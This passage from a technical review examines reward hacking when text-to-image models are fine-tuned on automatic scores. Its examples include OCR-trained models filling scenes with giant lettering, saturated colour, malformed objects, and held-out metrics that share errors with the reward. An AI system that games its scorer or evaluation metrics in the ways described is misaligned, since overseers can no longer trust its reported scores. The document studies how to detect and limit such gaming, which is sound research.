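On text accuracy, 82.6% of votes were ties, although the trained models' OCR scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. This suggests that people would rarely notice the 0.08 difference, but it doesn't prove that the difference came from OCR misreadings. Many ties would be likely even if the OCR software made no mistakes, because many of the images probably had no spelling errors.

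People noticed the loss of quality. The model with the highest OCR accuracy, 0.95, won only 8.1% of the quality votes, against 33.1% for the untrained model. It also did worst at matching the prompts, because they described whole scenes as well as the words to write. These are shares of a vote among several models, not head-to-head results. The untrained model and GDRO may have split the votes of people who liked detailed scenes, so a direct comparison with the untrained model could have gone even worse for the high-OCR model.

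The study collected 420 votes per question, but all on the same 20 sets of images, so only a few unusual prompts could shift the percentages a lot. Wang and colleagues were also comparing their own method with a competitor, and they don't give a KL weight for their Flow-GRPO runs. If they left out the KL penalty, Flow-GRPO would look worse than it does with its recommended settings. They ran no such study for GenEval, so the evidence for flat drawings is the images themselves.

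### Equal scores, unequal damage

GDRO and the earlier Flow-GRPO model both reached an OCR accuracy of 0.87, but GDRO won nearly twice as many quality votes. The reward therefore doesn't fully determine how the images look.

GDRO makes all its training images in advance, 16 per prompt, using the untrained model. It then trains on groups of six. Within a group, each image gets a target share for first place,

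share of image i = exp(r_i / 0.05) / Σ_j exp(r_j / 0.05),

where r is the OCR accuracy. A lead of 0.1 makes an image's share 7.4 times as large. Training moves the model toward these shares, then repeats the comparison for second place and so on. An extra term stops the best image in the group from becoming less likely.

The fixed stock of images may protect the scenes, because few of the untrained model's images would have giant lettering. Flow-GRPO, by contrast, keeps generating new images with the changed model, so once the letters start to grow, later groups contain even bigger ones that earn higher rewards.

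GDRO also failed when trained with a weaker constraint to stay close to the original model. It reached an OCR accuracy of 0.85 within about 100 updates, but the images had stripes across them. Stripes don't make text easier to read, so this looks more like unstable training than over-optimization for OCR accuracy. *GRPO-Guard* also reports horizontal and vertical stripes in images from FLUX.1-dev trained with DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO.

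*GRPO-Guard* traces part of the damage to a fault in how these methods limit each update. They divide the probability of a denoising step under the new model by its probability under the model that made the image. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, the update should stop pushing. But if the new model has shifted the average of the step by Δμ, the expected logarithm of the ratio is

−‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²h),

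where σ²h is the variance of the noise added at that step. This can never be positive, so the ratios tend to sit below 1. For well-rewarded images the limit is above 1, and in the researchers' measurements no step ever reached it. Nothing was restraining the updates that made such images more likely.

The researchers corrected the ratio and evened out the size of the updates across denoising steps. After 480 updates on OCR accuracy, the corrected method scored 0.93 and ordinary Flow-GRPO scored 0.94. ImageReward was 1.06 with the correction, the same as before training, and 0.82 without it. HPSv2 still fell from 0.293 to 0.286 with the correction, but it fell to 0.274 with ordinary Flow-GRPO.

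Researchers disagree about how much a KL penalty helps. Liang and colleagues say, without reporting measurements, that it mainly slows training, and that runs with and without it show similar damage once they reach the same reward. The public GenEval models, one trained with the penalty and one without, are evidence against this, at least for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Both score 0.95, but Zhang and Liu found that results for ten of the 553 prompts got noticeably worse without the penalty, compared with only one with it. Liang and colleagues also trained without classifier-free guidance, which may have changed their result.

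Even the penalised model lost variety. Using DINOv2, a network that compares what images show, Zhang and Liu found that the average distance between images for the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Some of that fall is harmless, because correct images resemble each other more than incorrect ones do.

For some skills, choosing among the untrained model's images may be better than training it. Zhang and Liu calculated that making eight images with the untrained model and using GenEval's detector to pick one would recover 90% of the trained model's gain on five of the six tasks. On position it would recover only 41%, since the untrained model got 16% of those images right. Choosing keeps the original model's style, but it takes eight times as much computation per picture.

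### Saturated colour and bare scenes

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B, the smaller version of the model, on three scores in separate runs. One came from the preference scorer HPSv2, which they call HPS. Another came from Grounding DINO, a different object detector from the one GenEval uses. The third came from ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt. Training lasted about 3,000 updates, but the published HPS curves stop at 1,200 because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

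The detector and HPS runs showed the trade-off described earlier, each raising its own kind of score and lowering the other's. The ORM run behaved like the detector run, and both also lowered DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently in any run. PickScore is so similar to HPS that it should have risen in the HPS run too if the images had become more appealing in general.

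The HPS model made images with vivid colours, dramatic lighting and busy backgrounds, often so saturated that they looked unreal. People tend to prefer a colourful picture to a dull one, and a scorer can learn that preference without learning when more colour makes a picture worse.

The detector and ORM models made simpler, flatter scenes centred on the requested objects, much like FLUX.1-dev after training on GenEval. Such bare scenes seem to be a common result of rewarding only whether the requested things are present. They aren't peculiar to GenEval's detector or to Flow-GRPO, because ORM has no explicit list of checks and Janus-Pro is autoregressive rather than a flow model.

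### Malformed objects and the scores that miss them

Hong and colleagues found malformed objects in all the runs, including bent tennis rackets, people with extra limbs or heads, and a human body merged with a bear's head. They call this a universal failure of the rewards. Their results suggest that training mostly failed to remove the defects rather than caused them. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that includes a rating of how faithfully images depict reality, the untrained model scored 0.764. The models trained on HPS, the detector and ORM scored 0.757, 0.783 and 0.756.

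*GRPO-Guard* reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, when trained on PickScore, began to draw people with distorted proportions and nearly identical faces. The training seemed to cause these defects, but HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward all rose while it ran, so none of them revealed the problem.

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test which scores detect such defects. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but human annotators found visible defects in only one. A score got 1 point for ranking the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 0.50.

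| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, chance alone could move an accuracy by about 0.07 in either direction, so HPS and DeQA are no better than guessing here. This is unsurprising for DeQA, which measures technical faults such as blur, because an image of a person with three legs can still be sharp. The aesthetic predictor did slightly worse than chance, which may be due to other differences between the paired images, such as colour or composition.

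The detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score. A bent tennis racket is still recognisable, so it satisfies a reward that only measures whether a racket is present. UnifiedReward also tied often, but when its scores differed, it scored the clean image higher 78% of the time. That is close to ArtifactReward's 81%, so UnifiedReward may be better at detecting defects than its accuracy suggests. Even so, a tie provides no training signal against the defect.

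### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own score, asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

ArtifactReward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If the model gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the image scores 0.25. In one test pair showing shoes and a wooden chair, the clean image scored 0.75 and the defective one 0.27. HPS scored the defective image slightly higher, at 0.336 compared with 0.329 for the clean one.

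The researchers used about 200 images, labelled as clean or defective, to improve the question they put to Qwen2.5-VL, without retraining the model. In each round, a program collects images that the model misclassifies with the current question, asks for an explanation of the mistakes, and uses it to rewrite the question. It then tests all the versions and keeps the ones that give the correct answers the highest probability. The original question was one short sentence about artifacts. An optimised version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

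This needs far less data than a preference scorer, and the question is easy to read and edit. But Hong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 202 test pairs separate from the images used to tune the question. If the two sets overlap, the 0.80 is probably too high.

They then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added to the reward, and tested the models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. For example, one prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the intended meaning, realism and aesthetic quality, which have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the overall score.

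| Janus-Pro-1B trained on | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.382 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.370 |
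| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.396 |

Realism rose in every run, by 0.085 to 0.145. The aesthetic score fell from 0.612 to 0.547 when ArtifactReward was added to HPS, but rose when it was added to the detector. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour, which fits the images. HPS had made the pictures too vivid and ArtifactReward toned them down, whereas the detector had made them plain, with no excess colour to lose.

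The larger Janus-Pro-7B gave similar results. Training with HPS alone made its images look more attractive but lowered realism from the untrained model's 0.547 to 0.475. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.661 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.653 to 0.582.

All these ratings come from automatic judges. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL are different models, but both judged whether an image looks realistic and may overlook some of the same defects. The HPS model's EvalAlign score also had a large gain, from 0.757 to 0.930, when training included ArtifactReward. A human comparison of the trained models would be stronger evidence.

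### Defect detectors as rewards

A defect detector can become a target like any other score. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, using FLUX.2-dev, a much stronger model than Janus-Pro-1B. They first trained it on a preference scorer together with checks on prompt fit, then examined 205 failures. The model repeatedly added garbled text that the prompt hadn't asked for and drifted toward photorealism even when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration.

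They built a detector for each problem. Garbled text is visible in a single image, but excessive photorealism is harder to define, so that detector compares the image with one that the original model made for the same prompt. They then tried two ways of using the detectors. In one, a clean image earned extra reward. In the other, a defect cancelled any positive reward from the preference scorer, while a clean image earned nothing extra. The second arrangement works as a veto:

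preference reward after veto = z − v · max(z, 0),

where z is the preference reward and v is 1 if a detector finds a defect and 0 otherwise.

The model trained with extra reward for clean images beat the original in 52.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the one trained with the veto won 63.5%. When PickScore replaced the researchers' own preference scorer, the figures were 41.9% and 57.1%. The veto probably worked better because extra reward lets a model raise its score by doing well on the detectors, even if the image is otherwise poor. Under the veto, the model can raise its score only by making an image that the preference scorer rates highly.

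The veto didn't improve the overall result, though. The model trained without detectors won 64.2% of comparisons with the researchers' scorer and 58.1% with PickScore, both slightly more than with the veto. Clean text accounted for 9% of the veto model's wins, compared with 3% without detectors, so the detectors seemed to change what the model was good at. Each result comes from a single training run, and the differences between the veto and no detectors are small enough to be chance.

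## Using scores left out of training to detect overfitting, 2025–2026

Once a score, such as a defect detector's, becomes part of the reward, it can no longer serve as an independent check. Researchers therefore usually train on some scores and report others that were left out of training. If the left-out scores also rise, or at least don't fall, the researchers conclude that the model hasn't overfitted.

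In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained FUDOKI, a model that builds images from discrete codes, on GenEval without a KL penalty, and its score rose from 0.61 to 0.93. On DrawBench prompts, five other scores also rose and only the aesthetic score fell slightly. They report no "evident reward hacking" on the scores they checked. But when they repeated the training with a KL penalty, the model reached the same 0.93 and did better on most of the other scores. Training without the penalty had therefore produced lower quality than was possible at the same GenEval score, which a comparison with only the untrained model did not show.

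### Prompts, metrics and judges

A researcher can hold out the prompts, the property that a score measures, or the network used to measure it. Each choice detects different problems, although papers often call all three "held-out".

Suppose a model is trained to draw the right number of mugs, scored by an object detector. Testing it on new prompts with the same detector shows whether it memorised the training prompts, but not whether it is exploiting the detector's errors. If the detector mistakes a flat red disc for a mug, it will probably make the same mistake on new prompts.

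An aesthetic score measures a different property, so it may show that the mugs have become ugly, but it provides almost no evidence about whether there are three of them. To check the count, the researcher needs a second way to measure it, such as a vision-language model that counts the mugs. This model may correctly exclude a disc that the detector counted as a mug, but like the detector, it won't register ugly lighting.

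One column of a results table can differ from training in more than one way. Zheng and colleagues trained on PickScore with prompts from Pick-a-Pic and measured PickScore on DrawBench, so that column uses new prompts but the same scoring model. Their aesthetic column uses new prompts and measures a property that wasn't in the reward.

### Reading the DiffusionNFT table

Zheng and colleagues propose DiffusionNFT, a training method that contrasts higher-scoring and lower-scoring images and doesn't use classifier-free guidance. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, OCR accuracy, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 together. They left the aesthetic score, ImageReward and UnifiedReward out of training and used them as out-of-domain checks.

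The table gives their results for that model, for untrained models, and for three public versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each trained with Flow-GRPO on a single score. Bold marks the scores used in training.

| Model | GenEval | OCR accuracy | Aesthetic | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.55 | 0.14 | 5.60 | 0.76 | 2.93 | 22.42 | 0.280 | 0.287 |
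| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.71 | 0.68 | 5.50 | 0.96 | 3.25 | 22.91 | 0.288 | 0.289 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 0.59 | 5.71 | 0.96 | 3.27 | 22.84 | 0.274 | 0.295 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, no guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 5.13 | −0.58 | 2.02 | 20.51 | 0.204 | 0.237 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 5.36 | 0.85 | 3.03 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 0.285 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | **0.95** | 0.66 | 5.32 | 1.06 | 3.18 | 22.51 | 0.274 | 0.293 |
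| Flow-GRPO on OCR accuracy | 0.66 | **0.92** | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.15 | 22.41 | 0.280 | 0.290 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 5.90 | 1.29 | 3.37 | **23.50** | 0.316 | 0.280 |
| DiffusionNFT on five scores | **0.94** | **0.91** | 6.01 | 1.49 | 3.49 | **23.80** | **0.331** | **0.293** |

HPSv2.1 is a held-out score for the model trained on PickScore, but a reward for the DiffusionNFT model.

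In the untrained models, where no one has optimised any of the scores, guidance raises all eight. It raises HPSv2.1 by 0.075, about twice as much as training on PickScore does. Eight scores that rise together may therefore reflect one general improvement and shouldn't count as eight separate confirmations.

FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rank in opposite orders on the aesthetic score and GenEval, although nobody trained either model on those scores in this experiment. Opposite rankings are therefore not a sign of overfitting by themselves. The useful comparison is between the same model's scores before and after training, with the same settings.

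### What the single-score models gained and lost

Training on PickScore raised HPSv2.1 from 0.279 to 0.316. The aesthetic score, ImageReward, UnifiedReward and OCR accuracy also rose. But GenEval, which measures accuracy on objects, counts and positions, fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and CLIPScore fell from 0.285 to 0.280. Preference and aesthetic scores alone would not have shown these declines.

The model trained on GenEval improved on ImageReward and UnifiedReward, but its HPSv2.1 score fell from 0.279 to 0.274 and its aesthetic score from 5.36 to 5.32. Both drops are small, and FLUX.1-dev also scores 0.274 on HPSv2.1. Training on OCR accuracy left HPSv2.1 almost unchanged and also lowered the aesthetic score by 0.04. In other runs, training on these rewards has produced flat or overcrowded images, but these public models seem to have kept their image quality fairly well. This may be because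 they were trained with a KL penalty, since their scores are close to those Liu and colleagues reported for training with one.

Other runs with the same rewards had much worse side effects. *DiffusionRVGE* (Wang and Pang, 2026) lists published results for another Flow-GRPO model trained on GenEval. That model scored 0.30 on OCR accuracy and 21.78 on PickScore, both well below the original model with guidance, whereas the public version in the table above improved on both. A held-out result therefore applies to one training run with its own settings and can't establish that GenEval, or any other score, is generally a safe or unsafe reward.

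The measured drop in a score left out of training also depends on the baseline. When Wang and Pang trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only on OCR accuracy, it reached 0.98 on that metric but often replaced the scene with large text on a flat background. Its ImageReward score was −0.93, which is 1.78 below the original model's 0.85 with guidance. But they trained and tested their model without guidance, and the original scores −0.58 without it, so the drop from the matching baseline is only 0.35.

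PickScore was even less informative. It fell only from 20.51 to 20.32 against the unguided baseline, even though the model was dropping whole scenes, possibly because PickScore was measured on DrawBench, where most prompts don't ask for a sign or a poster. The damage may have been worse on prompts that do. Held-out prompts are useful for testing whether a skill carries over, but a researcher looking for damage should also compute the held-out scores on the kind of prompt used in training.

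### The model trained on five scores

The DiffusionNFT model has the highest value in the table on all three scores left out of its training. Compared with the original model with guidance, it scores 0.65 higher on aesthetics, 0.64 higher on ImageReward and 0.46 higher on UnifiedReward. Although training began without guidance, the guided model is the fairer comparison because a user could turn on guidance without any training. ImageReward rose by 2.07 from the unguided starting point, but guidance alone would have provided 1.43 of that.

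These results are good evidence that the model's high reward did not come with a broad loss of visual appeal. They are weaker evidence that the model benefited from training on five scores at once, because the Flow-GRPO model trained only on PickScore made 83% of the same gain on the aesthetic score, 69% on ImageReward and 74% on UnifiedReward. The two models were trained with different methods, so the comparison is rough, but the gains on the held-out scores seem to come mostly from the preference rewards.

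Those two models differ most on GenEval, where the DiffusionNFT model scored 0.94 and the PickScore model 0.54. The DiffusionNFT model was trained with GenEval as a reward, and its test used new prompts but the same object detector. OCR accuracy has the same limitation, since none of the three held-out scores reliably tests spelling. To check the 0.94 on GenEval and the 0.91 on OCR accuracy, a researcher would need a different way of judging objects and a different text reader.

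Nor can any of the eight columns reveal a loss of variety.

### When the reward and the check share mistakes

A held-out score is most useful if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the reward. A small model shows why. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

trained score = quality + error A

check = quality + error B

Quality and both errors follow normal distributions with a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated to quality. The trained score is the sum of quality and error A. If someone selects images whose trained score is 1 point above average, their quality is on average 0.5 points above average, because quality and error A vary equally and so contribute equally to the difference.

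The check rises by the same 0.5 if error B is independent of error A. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, some of error A comes along too, and the check rises by

0.5 + 0.5ρ.

With a correlation of 0.6, the held-out score rises by 0.8, while quality still rises by only 0.5. The score looks more reassuring than in the previous case, although the images are no better.

This calculation assumes selection from a fixed set of ordinary images. Training can break that assumption because it changes which images the model makes. A model can learn to raise its score without making better images. For example, one model wrote the number of animals into its pictures. In an extreme case, training would raise error A by 1 and leave quality unchanged.

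| Change to the images | Quality | Check with independent errors | Check with errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select ordinary images with a trained score 1 point higher | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Train in a way that raises only error A by 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |

In the second row, a check with correlated errors rises by 0.6 without any improvement. Even this assumes that the errors stay correlated as they were for ordinary images, which they may not. The model might produce a pattern that only one network scores too highly, in which case the check would stay flat and reveal the problem. It might also produce something that both networks score too highly, such as very saturated colour, and their scores could then agree even more closely than before.

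PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP, so some of their errors are probably correlated. But scorers that share a backbone can still differ. Clark and colleagues found that little of the gain from training on PickScore carried over to HPSv2.

Scores with different backbones can still share errors. ImageReward, unlike HPSv2, uses BLIP, but both were trained on people's rankings of images, many of them generated by Stable Diffusion, and both reward the same shift toward depicting White people. Several of the usual metrics also detect malformed objects at close to chance, so they can agree while the bodies and tennis rackets in the images get worse.

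None of this gives a value for ρ. To estimate it, researchers would need human ratings of the same images to separate each scorer's mistakes from real quality. They would also need to repeat the measurement on images from trained models, because a correlation measured on ordinary images may not hold after training.

### GDRO's corrected score

Wang and colleagues, who developed GDRO, combined a trained score with a held-out one. They wanted a number that rises as a model learns its task and falls when the images deteriorate too much. Their corrected score is

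corrected score = r · (û − 3) + 0.2,

where r is OCR accuracy or GenEval and û is an average of UnifiedReward's ratings. UnifiedReward rates alignment with the prompt, coherence and style, on scales from 1 to 5. For OCR accuracy, û averages all three. For GenEval it leaves out alignment, because GenEval prompts don't describe scenery, and the alignment rating kept rising as details disappeared.

The table gives the results for FLUX.1-dev on the OCR task.

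| Model | OCR accuracy | Alignment | Coherence | Style | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.584 | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.26 | 0.449 |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 updates | 0.871 | 3.29 | 3.73 | 3.18 | 0.548 |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 updates | 0.954 | 3.12 | 3.71 | 3.05 | 0.481 |
| GDRO | 0.872 | 3.28 | 3.74 | 3.24 | 0.570 |

For Flow-GRPO after 160 updates, û is 3.40, so the corrected score is 0.871 × 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.548. After 400 updates OCR accuracy is higher, but û has fallen to 3.29 and the corrected score drops to 0.481. (GDRO's published value of 0.570 should be 0.565 according to the formula, which doesn't change the ranking.)

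The GenEval curves are similar. Flow-GRPO's GenEval score kept rising throughout training, but its corrected score peaked after about 100 GPU-hours and then fell. By 340 GPU-hours it was 0.464, about the same as the untrained model's 0.465. Wang and colleagues treat the peak as the point where reward hacking starts to dominate. With DPO, another training method they tested, the GenEval score rose while the corrected score fell and more and more images collapsed. GDRO's corrected score didn't rise throughout training either, and they acknowledge that it doesn't fully prevent reward hacking.

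A downward turn in the curve is a useful warning to look at the images, but the exact location of the peak is much less reliable because the constants are arbitrary. The researchers subtract 3 because most values of û fall between 3 and 4, and they add 0.2 to make the charts easier to draw. Adding 0.2 doesn't affect rankings, but subtracting 2 instead of 3 would rank the Flow-GRPO model with 400 updates above the one with 160.

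The corrected score also ranks the 400-update model above the untrained one, 0.481 to 0.449. In the human study, however, the untrained model won far more votes for both quality and match with the prompt. Subtracting 3.1 rather than 3 in the corrected score would put the untrained model slightly ahead. Because such a small change reverses the ranking, the formula can't determine how much improvement in spelling justifies a given loss of quality.

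UnifiedReward's scores only weakly reflected the damage. The coherence rating was just 0.05 lower for the model whose lettering had crowded out its scenes than for the untrained model. After 160 updates, the alignment rating was slightly higher than the untrained model's, although people had more often picked the untrained model as the better match to the prompt.

Wang and colleagues used the corrected score to compare settings for GDRO as well as to compare methods, and the settings they adopted did well on it. UnifiedReward is still a held-out score in the usual sense, because it was never part of GDRO's reward. But GDRO has an advantage on the corrected score if the researchers didn't tune the competing methods in the same way.

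### Four held-out judges in ReCAST

*ReCAST* compared varying each reward's influence over the denoising steps with keeping its weight fixed. All the models trained on CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore, plus either OCR accuracy or GenEval. The paper tested them on a wider set of held-out scores: the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward-2, a newer version of UnifiedReward.

Each comparison covered five sets of weights with three training runs per set, giving 15 matched pairs of models. This improves on the single runs in many papers because it shows how much the results vary.

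When OCR accuracy was one of the rewards, ReCAST won 11 to 13 of the 15 pairs on each held-out judge. The researchers then had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare ReCAST's images with those from fixed weights for 1,000 prompts, showing it each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first or second image. It chose ReCAST's images 57.2% of the time on average, but chose the fixed-weight images more often at one of the five sets of weights.

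When GenEval was among the rewards, ReCAST and fixed weights had nearly equal weighted totals on the trained scores (2.878 and 2.881), but ReCAST had a higher average on all four held-out judges. This advantage is uncertain because ReCAST won only 9 or 10 of the 15 pairs on each judge. If the methods were equally good and the pairs independent, ReCAST would win at least 9 pairs about 30% of the time and at least 10 about 15% of the time.

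Both methods scored lower on HPSv3 than the untrained model, even though both had trained on HPSv2, the earlier version of that score. HPSv3 fell from 9.19 to 8.02 with fixed weights and to 8.58 with ReCAST. The aesthetic score and UnifiedReward-2 also fell slightly with fixed weights but not with ReCAST. ImageReward rose from 1.02 to 1.20 with fixed weights.

HPSv2 and HPSv3 both estimate which images people would prefer, but HPSv3 was trained on newer images and uses a vision-language model instead of CLIP. It therefore provides a second measure of nearly the same thing, and its fall suggests that some of the gain on HPSv2 didn't reflect a general increase in appeal. The size of that gain is hard to determine because the paper's HPSv2 score for the untrained model, 0.213, looks like a result without guidance, while its ImageReward score looks like one with guidance. This uncertainty doesn't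 affect the comparison between ReCAST and fixed weights.

### A second judge from another model family

When one vision-language model helps train an image model and a closely related one grades the results, both may make the same mistakes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* with a method called Hindsight Twins. Their critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, identifies errors in generated images. Their main score was Soft-TIFA on GenEval 2, with the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions. They therefore added a judge from a different family, InternVL3.5-38B, and also ran the original GenEval, which uses an object detector.

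If the prompt specifies four brown monkeys and the image shows three, the critic writes a fuller description of the scene with the number left blank. The program makes two versions, one with "four" and one with "three". The image model predicts how to denoise the picture under each description, and training uses the difference between the two predictions. A simpler method makes the same comparison using the user's original wording, with "four brown monkeys" against "three brown monkeys".

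The table gives the results on all of these checks, plus OneIG-Bench, whose prompts describe fuller scenes.

| Model | Soft-TIFA, Qwen judge | InternVL judge | GenEval | OneIG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512, untrained | 33.9 | 50.4 | 73.9 | 82.9 |
| with the user's words | 43.2 | 57.2 | 77.9 | 83.0 |
| with Hindsight Twins | 45.3 | 59.2 | 77.3 | 84.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, untrained | 19.6 | 35.4 | 67.3 | 73.1 |
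| with the user's words | 24.8 | 41.1 | 72.1 | 72.6 |
| with Hindsight Twins | 30.7 | 47.9 | 74.1 | 76.1 |

The two vision-language judges use different parts of the scale, so changes in their scores are more informative than the scores themselves. Hindsight Twins raised Qwen-Image-2512's score by 11.4 points with the Qwen judge and 8.8 with InternVL, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's by 11.1 and 12.5. Because both judges show gains, the improvement is unlikely to come just from a quirk of the Qwen family. The rise on GenEval also supports this, since its object detector works very differently from a vision-language model.

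GenEval is not completely separate from the training prompts, which come from GenEval 2 and use the same short templates. The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with the user's words gained 4.8 points on GenEval but lost 0.5 on OneIG-Bench. Li and colleagues suggest that what it learned didn't carry over to prompts with fuller scenes. Testing only on new prompts built from the old templates would not have revealed this.

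The paper also includes a good test of which changes alignment judges fail to detect. The researchers instructed the critic to add warm sunset light to every scene it described. They then trained the image model with an older method that contrasts the critic's whole description with a short statement of the error. The model learned the sunset along with the correction, and sunset light appeared in more than 80% of its images. Qwen-Image-2512's Soft-TIFA score still rose from 31.8 to 37.6, because Soft-TIFA doesn't penalise lighting that nobody requested. With Hindsight Twins, both descriptions mention the same sunset, so it mostly cancels out, and the share of sunset images stayed at 2.4% or below.

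A second judge that only checks for the requested objects wouldn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues had to test for sunset light separately, and they knew to do so because they had written it into the critic's instructions. In ordinary training, researchers may not know which unwanted pattern to look for. Looking through a sample of images is still the simplest way to find one.

### What agreement and disagreement can establish

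If a held-out score rises with the reward, the improvement probably isn't specific to the trained scorer. This evidence is stronger the more the two scorers differ. Agreement among the Qwen judge, InternVL and GenEval's detector that a model draws the right objects is stronger evidence than agreement between PickScore and HPSv2 that its images look good. But even strong agreement is evidence only about what those scores measure, and doesn't establish that the model has kept its variety or that people would notice the gain.

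A rise in the check also doesn't show how much quality improved. In the illustration with correlated errors, the check rose by 0.8 when quality rose by 0.5. Reporting that several scores went up is therefore safer than treating their average rise as a measure of progress.

A fall in a held-out score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove overfitting. The reward and the held-out score may measure qualities that conflict. The held-out score may also be inaccurate for an unfamiliar style, which may be why two scores fell for the model trained on coloured shapes even though people preferred its images.

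Disagreement between two judges of the same quality is usually more informative than disagreement between judges of different qualities, because a trade-off can't explain it. At least one judge must be wrong, or the two must have tested different prompts. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, training FLUX.2-klein for twelve rounds with the older contrast method raised its Soft-TIFA score from 23.5 to 29.3 but lowered its GenEval score from 76.4 to 72.6. Both tests check whether the requested objects are in the image. The scores alone can't show whether the model learned to score higher with vision-language judges without drawing better objects, or whether GenEval's old detector missed objects drawn in the model's new style.

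### Years of reusing the same checks

A held-out score can gradually lose its independence even if no one trains on it. Researchers try several methods or settings, compare the held-out scores, and publish the version that does best. Others build on that version and repeat the process, so the field slowly optimises the held-out score by selecting methods that do well on it.

Papers are already reusing the same held-out scores. Flow-GRPO reported the aesthetic score, ImageReward and UnifiedReward on DrawBench in 2025, and Zheng and colleagues used the same three as their held-out scores. In 2026, Wan and colleagues used them again, and *ReCAST* used the first two with a newer UnifiedReward. Wang and Pang adopted all eight columns of the DiffusionNFT table. Their model, also trained on five scores, got 5.95 on the aesthetic score, 1.55 on ImageReward and 3.50 on UnifiedReward, compared with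 6.01, 1.49 and 3.49 for DiffusionNFT.

Picking the method with the highest score can distort such comparisons. Suppose 20 methods are equally good, and the check's errors vary between them with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest-scoring method will on average appear about 0.06 better than a typical one. The two ImageReward results above differ by the same amount, although the real size of the error is unknown.

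Testing more images reduces the part of this error that comes from random starting noise, but it doesn't remove a scorer's bias toward the style one method tends to produce, so that method can keep scoring higher on the same check for reasons unrelated to quality.

Researchers also add scores they had used as checks to the training reward. After Wang and Pang saw their OCR model replace scenes with text, they trained a new version that also had to maintain PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1. OCR accuracy stayed at 0.97 and the images they inspected kept their scenes. The fix was reasonable, and they state that GenEval, the aesthetic score, ImageReward and UnifiedReward were the only scores left outside the reward. But PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 were no longer evidence about side effects, because they now showed only how well the model did on its new rewards. GARDO makes the separation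 between training and evaluation less clear in another way, by using ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor to decide which images to penalise during training.

Regularly replacing some checks would slow this process. In *ReCAST*, HPSv3 scores showed a warning sign that ImageReward scores did not. Choosing the final model with one set of judges and reporting results on another that nobody looked at during development also helps. But a new judge may make the same mistakes as the old ones, so a human study is most valuable on the final images, after the researchers have stopped changing the method.

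## Training on several scores at once, 2025–2026

Training a model on one score often lowers another, but the two scores don't necessarily conflict. A picture of three red mugs in soft morning light would pass a GenEval-style check and get a high aesthetic score, even though training on counting alone can make the mugs ugly.

Some conflicts between scores come from the images themselves. The LAION aesthetic predictor gives lower scores to Cubist portraits even when the prompt specifies that style, and strong colour can raise a picture's HPSv2 score while making the picture look less realistic. No training method can maximise both scores in such cases.

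The DiffusionNFT model, trained on five scores, reached 0.94 on GenEval and had the highest aesthetic score in its table, so those two scores are compatible at least up to those values. A failed attempt to raise two scores together is less informative. It can't settle which kind of conflict is present, because a better method might succeed.

### Adding the scores together

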